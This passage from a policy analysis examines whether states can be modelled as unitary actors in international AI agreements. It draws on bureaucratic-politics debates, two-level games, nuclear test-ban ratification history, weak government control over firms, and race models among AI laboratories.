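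Krasner also doubted that officials' views follow from their jobs. As defense secretary, McNamara was much less warlike than the armed forces in 1962. In the Vietnam debates of 1966 and 1967, he favoured diplomacy while the secretary of state defended the military's prerogatives. Allison's evidence of bureaucratic delay also looked weaker on inspection. Allison had blamed a quarrel between the Central Intelligence Agency and the Air Force for a ten-day wait before a spy plane photographed western Cuba. But a flight attempted five days into the wait failed because of engine trouble, and bad weather caused further delay, so the quarrel could explain only half of the wait.

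On this view, agencies make their own policy when the president is not paying attention. Bendor and Hammond cite supporting evidence from Kohl, who tested several models of relations between presidents and subordinates in 1975. Kohl found that bureaucratic politics occurred mainly when the president and his aides neglected an issue or had no clear preferences about it.

This is a good reason to expect unified behaviour during a summit or a crisis, but a weaker one for the years that follow. The missile crisis took up virtually all of Kennedy's time, and no president could give an AI agreement that much attention for as long as a pause lasted. Presidents also don't appoint the heads of private AI companies. Krasner himself found Allison more convincing about how governments carry out decisions than about how they make them. During the blockade, the Navy was forcing Soviet submarines to surface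 without Kennedy and his advisers knowing it had made contact with them.

### Was the comparison fair?

Bendor and Hammond focused on Allison's logic, arguing that his rational actor model was too simple because it covered a single decision, with no uncertainty and no explicit account of how an opponent would react. In their words, rational choice models "were not given a fair test".

In one of their games, the United States chooses whether to inspect Cuba closely or casually, while the Soviet Union chooses whether to install missiles. Close inspection is worthwhile only if there are missiles to find, and missiles are worth installing only if inspection is casual, so whatever the two sides choose, one of them would prefer to switch. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, and with the American payoffs in the example, the Soviet Union installs missiles 60 per cent of the time. A better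 model of a unified state can therefore explain behaviour that looks erratic. If China sometimes allowed AI inspections and sometimes obstructed them, this would not prove that its ministries disagreed.

Officials with the same goal may disagree about how to reach it, so a quarrel does not prove that their aims conflict. Bendor and Hammond think such disagreement could account for much of the argument among Kennedy's advisers. The distinction matters because evidence can settle a dispute about whether a safety test works, but officials have to bargain over which ministry gets the budget. Bendor and Hammond also note that Kennedy seems to have wanted the blockade, though Allison's bargaining model treats policy as a result that no one intended.

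Their criticism shows that Allison did not refute the unitary actor model, but it does not show that the model is right. They argue that a president may struggle to control his subordinates when those officials have allies outside the executive branch, especially in Congress, or when they know more than he does. Even officials with identical goals can fail to coordinate if each sees a different part of the situation.

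### A test on the US Navy

Writers who rely on historical cases can choose the episodes that best suit their argument. *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (Rhodes, 1994) instead used statistics to study the US Navy, where Rhodes expected internal rivalry to have its greatest effect. Navy officers belong to informal "unions" of aviators, submariners and surface sailors. If office and loyalty determine policy, a chief of naval operations, the Navy's top officer, should favour his own union.

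Rhodes compared the chiefs' backgrounds with three outcomes: the share of procurement money spent on aircraft in the budgets for 1956 to 1988, the types of warship built from 1953 to 1988, and changes in the make-up of the fleet from 1950 to 1986. He allowed for the effects of war and, in the budget analysis, for a long-term trend. Knowing which union held power did not help predict the outcomes. The chief's background had no significant effect on aircraft spending, and chiefs who were submariners did not build a larger share of submarines.

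Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer, said in his memoirs that he had corrected an excessive emphasis on aviation. But aircraft averaged 34.5 per cent of the procurement budget under him and 35.5 per cent under his three predecessors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rhodes found that shared ideas about naval warfare explained changes in the fleet better than the interests of the Navy's branches did. Evidence of feuding over AI policy calls for similar caution, because much of it comes from the people involved.

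Rhodes's findings do not rule out an internal bargain in the Navy. The unions may have agreed on stable shares that no chief could easily change. That would be close to the case of fixed weights, in which a divided organisation behaves like a single actor. The budgets also came from only about ten chiefs, too few to exclude a modest effect. And Rhodes studied which ships the Navy acquired and kept, so his findings provide little evidence about whether officers would obey a limit they disliked.

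### A checklist

A modeller can treat a state as one actor in an AI agreement if three conditions hold well enough for the promise in question.

| Condition | What to ask | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent aims | Would the state still make the same choice if another official set the agenda, or if an irrelevant option disappeared? | The model assigns the state a preference that it does not have |
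| Shared information | Do the people who decide know what laboratories and agencies know about AI's progress and dangers? | The state acts on a wrong estimate, or too late |
| Control over execution | Would agencies and firms carry out the order, and would leaders find out if they did not? | A sincere promise is a poor guide to behaviour |

A state can meet one condition and fail another. For example, an all-powerful leader gives a state consistent aims but may not know what is happening in a laboratory. All three conditions are easier to meet for a hotline than for a pause in AI development.

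Whether it is safe to treat a state as a single actor can also depend on which choice it makes in a race model. If a country's AI companies already want to race, its government needs little control over them to race but a great deal to stop. The same state may therefore behave as a single actor when it chooses to race but not when it chooses to stop.

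## How do divisions at home change what governments can agree to?

A leader who wants to limit AI development must agree on terms with a foreign government and win over the people at home who could block the deal. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes this as a two-level game. Negotiators from the two countries bargain over a text at the first level, and each country's legislators, agencies and interest groups accept or reject it at the second. A country's win-set is the set of deals that these domestic groups would accept, and the two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

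Putnam used "ratification" to mean any domestic decision that a deal needs, whether or not anyone votes. The US Senate ratifies treaties by a two-thirds majority, but ratification in Putnam's sense also fails if a government promises austerity to the International Monetary Fund and the country's trade unions refuse to cooperate. In 1930, Japan's armed forces had a special role in approving a treaty on the size of navies. Whoever ratifies a deal can only accept or reject the text, because any change reopens the international talks.

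The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the theory of veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement is needed to change policy. He showed that adding one can shrink the range of changes they would all accept or leave it the same, but can never widen it. The range stays the same if the new player would accept everything the existing ones accept. A government with ten agencies that think alike may therefore have more room to negotiate than one with two agencies that disagree.

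### Bargaining over test days

Suppose two states are negotiating how many days a developer must test a frontier AI model before releasing it. Leader A would accept anything from 20 to 80 days, and leader B anything from 30 to 90. If the leaders alone decided, they could agree on any number from 30 to 80.

But A's industry ministry rejects any delay longer than 50 days because delays reduce its firms' sales. B's security ministry rejects any delay shorter than 60 days because its testers need that long to look for dangerous abilities. If both ministries can block a deal, there is no length that both countries can accept.

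| Who must consent | A's win-set (days) | B's win-set (days) | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two leaders | 20–80 | 30–90 | 30–80 |
| The leaders and A's industry ministry | 20–50 | 30–90 | 30–50 |
| The leaders and B's security ministry | 20–80 | 60–90 | 60–80 |
| The leaders and both ministries | 20–50 | 60–90 | None |
| The same, after an exemption for A's firms | 20–65 | 60–90 | 60–65 |

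A unitary actor model uses only the first row. When the talks fail, a modeller who relies on this model will conclude that one leader never wanted an agreement, and may recommend putting pressure on leader A. The pressure would achieve nothing, because leader A would already accept 80 days.

A better remedy is a side payment, meaning something given to a veto player in return for consent. In the 1970s, Jimmy Carter's White House offered public works projects to win over wavering senators on the treaty that returned the Panama Canal to Panama. Leader A might exempt minor updates to models that have already passed their tests. If this persuades the industry ministry to accept 65 days for new models, a deal becomes possible at 60 to 65 days. Putnam advised judging a side payment by how much it helps ratification, regardless of its value to the country as a whole. A tax cut for all of A's businesses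 might cost far more than the exemption and still not persuade the industry ministry.

B also has to accept the exemption. Its security ministry may suspect that A's firms will pass off new models as updates. If the ministry responds by demanding 70 days for everything else, the overlap disappears again.

### When tied hands are an advantage

A negotiator might welcome a difficult ministry because the side with less room to give way gets better terms, as the second and third rows of the table show. Suppose leader A prefers short tests, leader B prefers long ones, and they always settle halfway between the shortest and longest possible deals. If no ministry can object, they agree on 55 days. If only A's industry ministry can object, they agree on 40, and if only B's security ministry can, they agree on 70.

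Putnam took this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. American negotiators used the tactic on Panama, warning its government several times that any canal treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. Diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship find it harder to claim that someone at home will block a deal, so Chinese negotiators may gain less from the tactic than American ones. The tactic is also dangerous if both sides use it, as the fourth row shows.

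A ministry that is hard to satisfy helps a leader only if both want to push the terms in the same direction. If leader A privately favoured 70 days of testing, the industry ministry's limit of 50 would keep him from accepting terms that leader B would gladly offer.

Negotiators also have a reason to exaggerate opposition at home. Leader A might claim that his ministry will accept no more than 40 days, and leader B may have no way to check. Putnam cites research by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that governments in international crises seldom tried to assess each other's internal politics and did badly when they tried. But a negotiator who complains too much about his ministries makes his promises less valuable. Suppose that B would gain 10 from an agreement and nothing if A failed to ratify it. If B thinks A has a 70 per cent chance of ratifying, the offer is worth only 7 to B,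 who will ask for more in return. B may even pretend to doubt A to get a better offer.

### Promises that a leader cannot deliver

Putnam distinguished two ways of breaking a promise. Voluntary defection is the deliberate cheating that the prisoner's dilemma describes. Involuntary defection happens when a government cannot get a deal approved or carried out at home. If the leaders in the testing example agreed to 55 days without consulting anyone, both ministries would refuse, and both leaders would break a promise they had meant to keep.

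Leaders and negotiators have made trade promises that they could not deliver. American negotiators agreed in the 1960s to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress did not approve the change. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, could not keep a promise on textiles that he had made to Richard Nixon. A separate danger is that officials may break limits after their government has approved them. A government that has changed its mind can also falsely blame its legislature, and one that ordered a breach can falsely blame a rogue laboratory.

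Sometimes a leader blocks a deal that has enough support at home. In 1919 perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and the Senate would have supported the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, and Britain and France would have accepted them. President Woodrow Wilson refused, and the Senate never ratified the treaty. Because negotiators can also veto a deal, the available deals may be fewer than those in the overlap between the win-sets.

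### Allies on the other side of the table

Internal disagreement can also make a deal possible. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 per cent growth, and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments kept almost all of these promises. Putnam found that a minority inside each government had already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding, but had been too weak to get it.

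The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to be reluctant and let others push him into a stimulus he privately favoured. In Japan, the trade ministry used American pressure as an argument against the finance ministry. American officials occasionally invited foreign governments to press Washington harder on oil. If each country had been united behind its original policy, no one there would have supported these foreign demands.

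Putnam illustrates this with two possible deals, X and Y, and two countries. Voters are evenly split in the first country, while nearly all of them agree in the second.

| Ranking, best first | Divided country | United country |
|---|---|---|
| X, no deal, Y | 45% | 90% |
| Y, no deal, X | 45% | 0% |
| Y, X, no deal | 10% | 10% |

In the divided country, 55 per cent prefer X to no deal, and 55 per cent prefer Y to no deal, so its negotiator can get either deal approved. In the united country, everyone would accept X, but only 10 per cent would accept Y. If the foreign government insists on Y, it can reach an agreement only with the divided country. This does not contradict Tsebelis, because the divided country has one body that decides by majority vote. If those who accept only X and those who accept only Y each had a veto, neither deal would pass.

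Domestic division helps governments reach a deal most when people want different things from it, but hurts when they want the same things and differ only in how much they would risk to get them. American hawks and doves, for example, both want an arms treaty to cut the other side's missiles, so their division mainly makes ratification less certain. An AI agreement limited to one safety rule might resemble this case. One that also covered chip exports or commercial access could win supporters who don't care about safety.

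The Bonn summit is weak evidence for such a bargain between the United States and China. Friendly governments met there to discuss economics, and Putnam expected foreign persuasion to work better in that setting than in military talks. Pressure from an adversary can discredit the people it is meant to help. Putnam also developed his theory from the Bonn summit, so the theory's success in explaining it is not an independent test. Nuclear negotiations are harder cases for the theory.

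### The price of the 1963 test ban

The United States and the Soviet Union had been trying to negotiate an end to nuclear testing since the mid-1950s. Underground tests were the obstacle because they were hard to detect from abroad. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, concluded in June 1963 that a complete ban without adequate on-site verification would be incompatible with national security, according to the Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963). But the Kremlin was worried about on-site inspections.

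Negotiators solved the problem by leaving out underground tests. After only 12 days of talks that July, they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Narrowing the ban had much the same effect as the exemption in the testing example.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff still had doubts. In a secret assessment dated 12 August, *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, they concluded that the Soviet Union would probably keep its lead in very large weapons and could use underground tests to catch up with the United States in small ones. They thought that the political benefits, such as a deeper split between Moscow and Beijing, made up for this. They worried most that a "euphoria in the West" would weaken support for military spending. They backed the treaty on condition that the government adopt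 four safeguards, whose later history appears in the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report for Congress, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

| What the Joint Chiefs asked for | What became of it |
|---|---|
| An aggressive, continuing programme of underground tests | Tests continued until September 1992 |
| Modern weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists | Congress set up a programme in 1993 to preserve this expertise |
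| Readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly | President Gerald Ford reduced it to a basic capability in 1976, and Congress barred funding for it in 1993 |
| Better detection of violations and of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity | The Senate made monitoring and intelligence separate safeguards in 1990 |

The Senate's Democratic and Republican leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, then asked President Kennedy to put his assurances in writing. Kennedy's *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963) contained eight assurances, which covered the Joint Chiefs' requests and added promises about Cuba, East Germany and the president's freedom to use nuclear weapons. The letter helped win Dirksen's support, and other senators followed him. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it would have failed if 15 supporters had switched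 sides. It was backed by 83 per cent of voting Democrats and 76 per cent of voting Republicans.

A unitary model predicts the treaty quite well. Both countries gained from ending atmospheric tests, and each could detect cheating without sending inspectors. The model can also explain some of the safeguards, since a cautious state would prepare in case the other side abandoned the treaty. It explains their timing less well. If the United States had been one actor, it would have settled its precautions before signing on 5 August, without making further promises to its own generals and senators.

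The safeguards also reduced what the treaty achieved. In 1971 Carl Walske, a Defense Department official responsible for atomic energy, said that underground tests since 1963 had made effective Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles possible. The United States had stopped testing in the atmosphere, but the government had secured approval for that by promising to keep improving its weapons.

### What Soviet diplomats were not told

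Sometimes one part of a government weakens its own negotiators by withholding facts from them. This happened on the Soviet side of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969. According to The Washington Monthly's *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*, Vladimir Semenov, the diplomat who led the Soviet delegation, became confused at an early session about whether the American Minuteman or the Soviet SS-9 was the larger missile. Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, the delegation's senior officer, corrected him. Ogarkov later urged an American delegate to stop talking so specifically about Soviet military hardware, because such matters "need not concern our civilian colleagues".

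Former Soviet officials later described the problem as a general one. In a conference transcript held by the National Security Archive, one recalls that no Soviet diplomat, not even the top ambassadors, knew the country's military doctrine. In another transcript from the archive, an official praises the cooperation among the soldiers, diplomats and intelligence officers who negotiated in Geneva, but says the military did not always tell the others everything. He isn't sure whether the officers at the talks were hiding information or had never received it. These are recollections, and participants in the talks have reasons to blame the armed forces for what they themselves didn't know.

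A unitary model assumes that a state's negotiators know everything the state knows. Semenov did not, so he could hardly have judged by himself which limits his own armed forces would find hard to accept, or proposed a trade between two kinds of missile. Any such idea had to come from the officers or go through them, which gave the Soviet military influence over the terms even without a formal vote.

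Even so, the two countries signed the SALT I agreements in 1972. The Soviet delegation included many officers who knew the facts, and each government could count the other's missile silos from satellites. Secrecy within the Soviet government also cannot explain every evasive answer. The Soviet refusal to define a "heavy" missile precisely may have been meant to keep information from Soviet diplomats, but a perfectly unified government that wanted to build larger missiles would have refused too. An uninformed diplomat would be a greater handicap in talks about AI, because satellite photographs cannot show what a model can do.

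### The same method fails in 1999

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, also bans underground tests. President Bill Clinton followed Kennedy's example and attached six safeguards, including maintaining the weapons laboratories and being ready to resume testing if necessary. General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified that the chiefs supported ratification with these safeguards. Senators adopted an amendment that would have made them binding on later presidents.

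The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999. It needed 67 votes and received 48, with 51 senators against and one voting present. Bower (2008) notes that observers considered this the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency.

A unitary model would wrongly predict ratification here. The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, the president had signed the treaty, and the country's most senior military officers supported it. Ratification would have required the United States to give up little and would have put pressure on other countries to stop testing. Opponents argued that other states could hide militarily useful tests, and that only testing could prove that American weapons still worked. Even if the Senate was assessing the national interest differently, the United States then had two assessments at once, and a foreign government that had relied on the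 president's would have wrongly expected ratification.

The safeguards probably failed in 1999 partly because that year's treaty banned underground tests. The 1963 treaty allowed them, and the Joint Chiefs' first request that year was for more of them. In 1999 many opponents wanted to keep the option of testing underground, which better laboratories and monitoring could not replace. Party rivalry had also grown. Every Democrat who voted in 1999 supported the treaty, but only 7 per cent of Republicans did, compared with 76 per cent in 1963. Two votes are not enough to tell how much of that fall came from the broader ban and how much from party rivalry.

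The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, but a decade later the United States still had not resumed testing, so it was doing what the treaty required without having ratified it. Senate approval alone would not have brought the treaty into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first, and in 2009 nine of them, including China, had not.

### Why hawks can sell arms control more easily

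People often say that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that a leader known for distrusting a rival can make peace with it more easily than one known for wanting peace. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) revised this idea in *The Ratification Premium*, arguing that doves, who give less priority to military strength, can also get arms treaties ratified but must make larger concessions at home. They supported the argument with a formal model and a comparison of four treaties.

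In the model, a country divides its resources between its armed forces and everything else. If it spends a share *m* on its forces and its rival spends *r*, a politician's payoff is

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *r*),

where *g* measures how highly that politician values a military edge. Suppose that both countries spend 25 per cent and a treaty would cut both to 15 per cent. With illustrative values of *g*, the payoffs are these:

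| Politician | No treaty | Both countries cut | The rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (*g* = 0.6) | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.075 |
| Hawk (*g* = 2) | 1.75 | 1.85 | 1.60 |

A dovish president gains from the treaty even if the rival cheats, because he wanted to spend less anyway, while a hawkish one gains only if the rival complies. If a hawkish president signs, a senator who shares his values but hasn't seen his intelligence about the rival can therefore infer that the rival is likely to comply. The senator can't infer this when a dovish president signs, so he will vote for the treaty only if he already thinks the chance of compliance is at least 60 per cent.

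A dovish president can get around this with the help of an endorser, a senator who specialises in defence and knows what the president knows. Such senators tend to be hawkish, and one from the other party may also gain by denying the president a victory. If this political gain is worth 0.2 to a senator with the hawk's payoffs, the president can win his endorsement by offering him something worth 0.1 when the rival will comply. When the rival will cheat, the offer must be worth 0.35. Other senators who see that the endorser accepted 0.1 can conclude that the treaty is safe, even though they know he got something in return for his endorsement.

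Kreps and colleagues then compared two pairs of treaties with Moscow. In each pair, a Republican president signed one treaty and a Democrat the other.

| Treaty | President | What he paid at home | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | Submarine and bomber programmes that he already favoured | Two agreements passed, each 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | An increase of about 4 per cent in the defence budget | Carter withdrew it |
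| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush (Republican) | Very little | Passed with no votes against |
| New START, 2010 | Barack Obama (Democrat) | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear forces | Passed 71–26 |

Carter wanted Sam Nunn as his endorser, a Democratic senator from Georgia whom colleagues trusted on military questions. Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by 4 to 5 per cent after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3. Carter resisted for months and then announced about 4 per cent on 12 December 1979. Later that month, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Few senators still believed a treaty would be safe, and Carter gave up on ratification.

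Obama spent much of 2010 seeking support for the New START treaty from Jon Kyl, a Republican senator who had long opposed arms control treaties. He promised $80 billion for nuclear weapons and later added more than $4 billion, but Kyl withdrew his support. Obama kept the offer open, and another Republican, Bob Corker, endorsed the treaty instead. A president can therefore make a side payment and still fail to win over the person it was meant for.

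These comparisons are imperfect because in both pairs the Democrat's treaty came second, when relations with Moscow were worse. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan hurt SALT II's chances in the Senate, and New START followed Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia. New START also contained new inspection rules for senators to question, whereas the Moscow Treaty relied on existing ones. The timing and terms of these treaties may therefore partly explain why Democratic presidents conceded more in seeking ratification. Kreps and colleagues found no significant difference between Democratic and Republican presidents' ratification rates across all major American arms treaties with Moscow since 1945. They also point out that a senator who distrusts a treaty and one who wants the president to fail may behave the same way.

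In the model, the rival offers a fixed concession and cannot react to what the president promises his own senators. Moscow did not object to the extra spending that Carter and Obama offered, but an AI agreement might be more fragile. If an American president won votes for a limit on training by promising more money for military AI, Beijing might decide that its own restraint was no longer safe.

Nuclear treaties also affect few companies, so they attract little commercial lobbying. Kreps and colleagues contrast them with trade, where many interest groups inform Congress and expect something in return for their support. Frontier AI is closer to trade in this respect. A president negotiating an AI agreement would have more groups to satisfy and less of an information advantage over Congress.

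### Does it take a dove in Beijing?

The hawk's advantage depends on an audience that knows less than the leader does. Goldfien (2025) argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that hawks therefore have this advantage mainly with voters. An autocrat doesn't have to persuade voters, and the officials who can restrain him usually know foreign affairs well enough to judge a deal for themselves. A dovish autocrat can therefore act on his wish to cooperate. By this account, former enemies are most likely to improve relations when a hawk leads the democracy and a dove leads the autocracy.

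Goldfien examines two such pairs: Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev at the end of the Cold War, and Israel's Menachem Begin and Egypt's Anwar Sadat in the late 1970s. In both, the hawk's reputation reassured his public, while the dove's eagerness made him an attractive partner. But both cases paired a hawk with a dove and both succeeded, so they can't show how often such pairs fail or whether other combinations work as well.

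The argument also assumes that the elites around an autocrat can evaluate an agreement. That is reasonable for a border dispute that generals have studied for decades. But the same generals might know too little about AI to judge whether a safety test could reveal a dangerous model, and so might not trust a dove's assurances. A Chinese leader with a reputation for toughness might then have the advantage that Goldfien finds for hawks in democracies.

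## What if a government cannot fully control its firms and agencies?

Once everyone who can block an agreement has accepted it, officials, soldiers and engineers still have to carry it out. Economists call the difficulty of getting them to do this the principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent, who may have other aims and usually knows more about the work. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes two common forms: hidden action, where the principal cannot see whether the agent is serving it faithfully, and hidden information, where the principal cannot fully judge the agent's abilities before handing over the task. A government that orders a pause may face both, because it may not see what a data centre is running or know which laboratory is close to a dangerous capability.

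People who want the same outcome may still work against each other if they know different things. For example, an engineer who supports the pause might start a training run that he wrongly believes is under the limit. The Restatement of Agency, an American legal reference work quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), explains why control is always incomplete: "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands".

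Ministries and armed forces exist to carry out a government's decisions, but a private AI company answers to its owners, and a government can direct it only through laws, contracts and inspections. Government control over companies is therefore likely to be weaker. The arithmetic below shows how even small weaknesses in control can affect an agreement.

### Twenty sites and one promise

Suppose an agreement covers 20 data centres in one country, and each has a 98 per cent chance of complying for a year, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67 per cent. Even if the government sincerely meant to comply, at least one centre would breach the agreement in about one year out of three.

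**Chance of no breach (illustrative numbers)**

| Sites | Over one year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 90% | 74% |
| 20 | 67% | 30% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.2% |

A unitary actor model treats a country as if it had one site, however many data centres it has. A country with 20 sites would need each site to have about a 99.5 per cent chance of complying for the year to have a 90 per cent chance of passing without a breach.

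The calculation assumes that sites breach the agreement independently. Sites that share an owner or a careless inspector may breach it together. In the extreme case where all 20 always behave alike, the chance of a year without a breach rises back to 98 per cent, but any breach involves all 20 sites.

One noncompliant site may also be too small to matter, but that depends on the agreement. A hotline can still work if one official doesn't pick up the phone. A small site can do more to undermine a limit on training, because research speeds up more slowly than computing power grows. In Gan's agreement model, discussed earlier, quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace. By the same rule, a site with a twentieth of a country's computing power could do research at about 22 per cent of the pace of all the sites combined.

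### What does a breach reveal?

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that inspectors find an undeclared training run and the other country must decide whether the government ordered it. Before the discovery, that country put the chance of deliberate cheating at 5 per cent. If the government were cheating, inspectors would make a finding like this 60 per cent of the time. If it were honest, they would still find a run by a rogue unit 20 per cent of the time, which is roughly the rate expected from the 20 sites if inspectors detected a breach in 60 per cent of the years when one occurred.

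Suppose 50 of 1,000 such governments cheat, and inspectors find evidence against 30 of them. Inspectors find the same evidence in 190 of the 950 countries with honest governments, because firms or agencies there broke the rules on their own. Only 30 of the 220 governments under suspicion, or about 14 per cent, cheated. A unitary actor model leaves out firms and agencies that act on their own, and therefore the 190 honest cases, so the chance that a suspected government cheated becomes 100 per cent.

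Whether a country blames a violation on the other government or on a rogue laboratory could decide whether the agreement survives. In Gan's game, restarting is worth 1.0 to a country, and waiting is worth 0.6 if the other government is cheating. A country that reasoned from the unitary model would restart at once, because it would treat any violation as the government's choice. But suppose that waiting is worth 2.5 if the other government is honest and stops the rogue laboratory in time. With a 14 per cent chance of deliberate cheating, waiting is then worth about 2.2 on average, and restarting is the better choice only if that chance exceeds 79 per cent.

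But this patience also helps governments that cheat deliberately, because they too can blame a rogue laboratory. Gan assumes that inspectors' findings are truthful and public, and that each timely finding leads the other country to restart. If that country excuses some findings, only the rest deter cheating. With the most monitoring that both countries would pay for, a breakout is unattractive at the start of the pause only if the other country responds to at least 57 per cent of findings. If cheating became safer, the 5 per cent estimate would also soon be too low. Once it reached 25 per cent, the same finding would make deliberate cheating as likely as not.

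The accused government's response can help separate the two cases. Suppose that 90 per cent of honest governments would let inspectors into the site, but only 30 per cent of cheating ones would. A refusal then raises the chance of deliberate cheating from 14 to 53 per cent, and access lowers it to 5 per cent. This test works less well on a weak government, which may refuse because it cannot make its own army or a powerful company admit the inspectors.

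### How long can a response take?

An inquiry takes time, and so does restarting a paused research programme. In Gan's agreement game, the leader's response window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any delay before the leader restarts. The catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, and the window must be at least 6.89 months. If the delay exceeds about 5.1 months, the agreement cannot work even on its first day.

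Gan reports results for delays of up to two months. The later rows below come from applying the same condition to his catch-up times and interpolating between the months he reports.

| Delay before restarting (months) | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 9.89 | about 7 |
| 4 | 10.89 | about 4 |
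| 5 | 11.89 | less than 1 |
| 6 | 12.89 | never |

The delay in this calculation is the time a country takes to respond to a breach, so divisions inside that country can undermine deterrence even if its rival is perfectly unified. Slowness in the accused country adds to the delay when the leader waits for it to act. If the leader gives the other government two months to find and stop a rogue laboratory, and then needs one month to restart, the total delay is three months. Giving a weak government time to act therefore uses up time that protects the leader from a dishonest one.

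The limit of 5.1 months applies only to this example. Halving the cost of monitoring raises the limit to about 8.6 months. If diffusion supplied 41 per cent of the follower's early progress instead of 81 per cent, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months, and the leader could accept a delay of only about three weeks.

Commercial pressure could shorten the delay before work restarts, because companies that resent a pause will probably need little encouragement to resume. Those companies are also hard to hold back during a pause.

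### Who pays when a state retaliates?

Deterrence works on whoever expects to suffer the punishment. Suppose that a firm would gain 10 from a secret training run, and that a rival state would respond with measures that do 100 in damage to the firm's country. If the firm bears 2 per cent of that damage, it still comes out 8 ahead, even if it is sure that the rival will find out. To deter the firm directly, the rival would have to threaten damage of more than 500. In Gan's example, the lowest level of monitoring that deters a government catches 32 per cent of breaches in time. At that rate, the threatened damage would have to exceed 1,560 to deter the firm. A threat that large would be hard to believe, and most of the harm would fall on people who had nothing to do with the breach.

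The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same problem in the market for AI. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and careful companies risk losing customers to less careful ones. International retaliation for a secret breach would often also be diffuse and delayed, since it would fall on a whole country, perhaps months later, and the rival might not know which laboratory was responsible. A military agency could even benefit from retaliation, because a more hostile rival would help it argue for a larger budget.

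The threat therefore deters the firm only if its own government turns the harm to the country into a penalty for the firm. If that government would catch the firm half the time, a fine of more than 20 would cancel the expected gain of 10, but a firm worth 15 could not pay it. Tan similarly argued in *The Suicide Region* (2025) that a race stops only if the racers themselves bear the losses from a catastrophe, and calculated how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile. No company could pay for a global catastrophe, so in practice the penalty would have to come earlier, when the company breaks a limit.

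*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) raises doubts about whether private penalties are enough. In the experiment, people played in pairs, each choosing repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

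In an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. This suggests that a penalty may do little if a company sees its competitors pulling ahead. The evidence is modest, however, because the hypotheses the researchers registered in advance failed and these patterns come from exploratory analysis. Companies, with their lawyers and boards, may also weigh penalties more carefully than people playing a short game.

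### Three laboratories in one country

Besides being possible sources of a breach, firms race each other, and several economists have modelled them as the players. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories in one country. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. It uses a fixed 5 per cent for safety and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three, and finishing early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize.

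A laboratory will accept another month of delay if the delay reduces danger by enough. Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. With *N* laboratories, the reduction must be at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 per cent, which reflects impatience for profits. The sensitivity *κ*, 0.075, measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π*, 0.5, is the prize's share of the industry's total value. For three laboratories, the formula gives about 8.3 per cent a month. If a common rule set the same research share for all three to maximise their joint value, a reduction of only 0.25 per cent would justify a month's delay.

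The racing figure is 33 times higher for two reasons. Each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates, so *r* becomes *Nr*. Each also hopes to take the prize from the others, although the industry as a whole gains nothing from this. This second motive accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 per cent.

| Who decides | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the race (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
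|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
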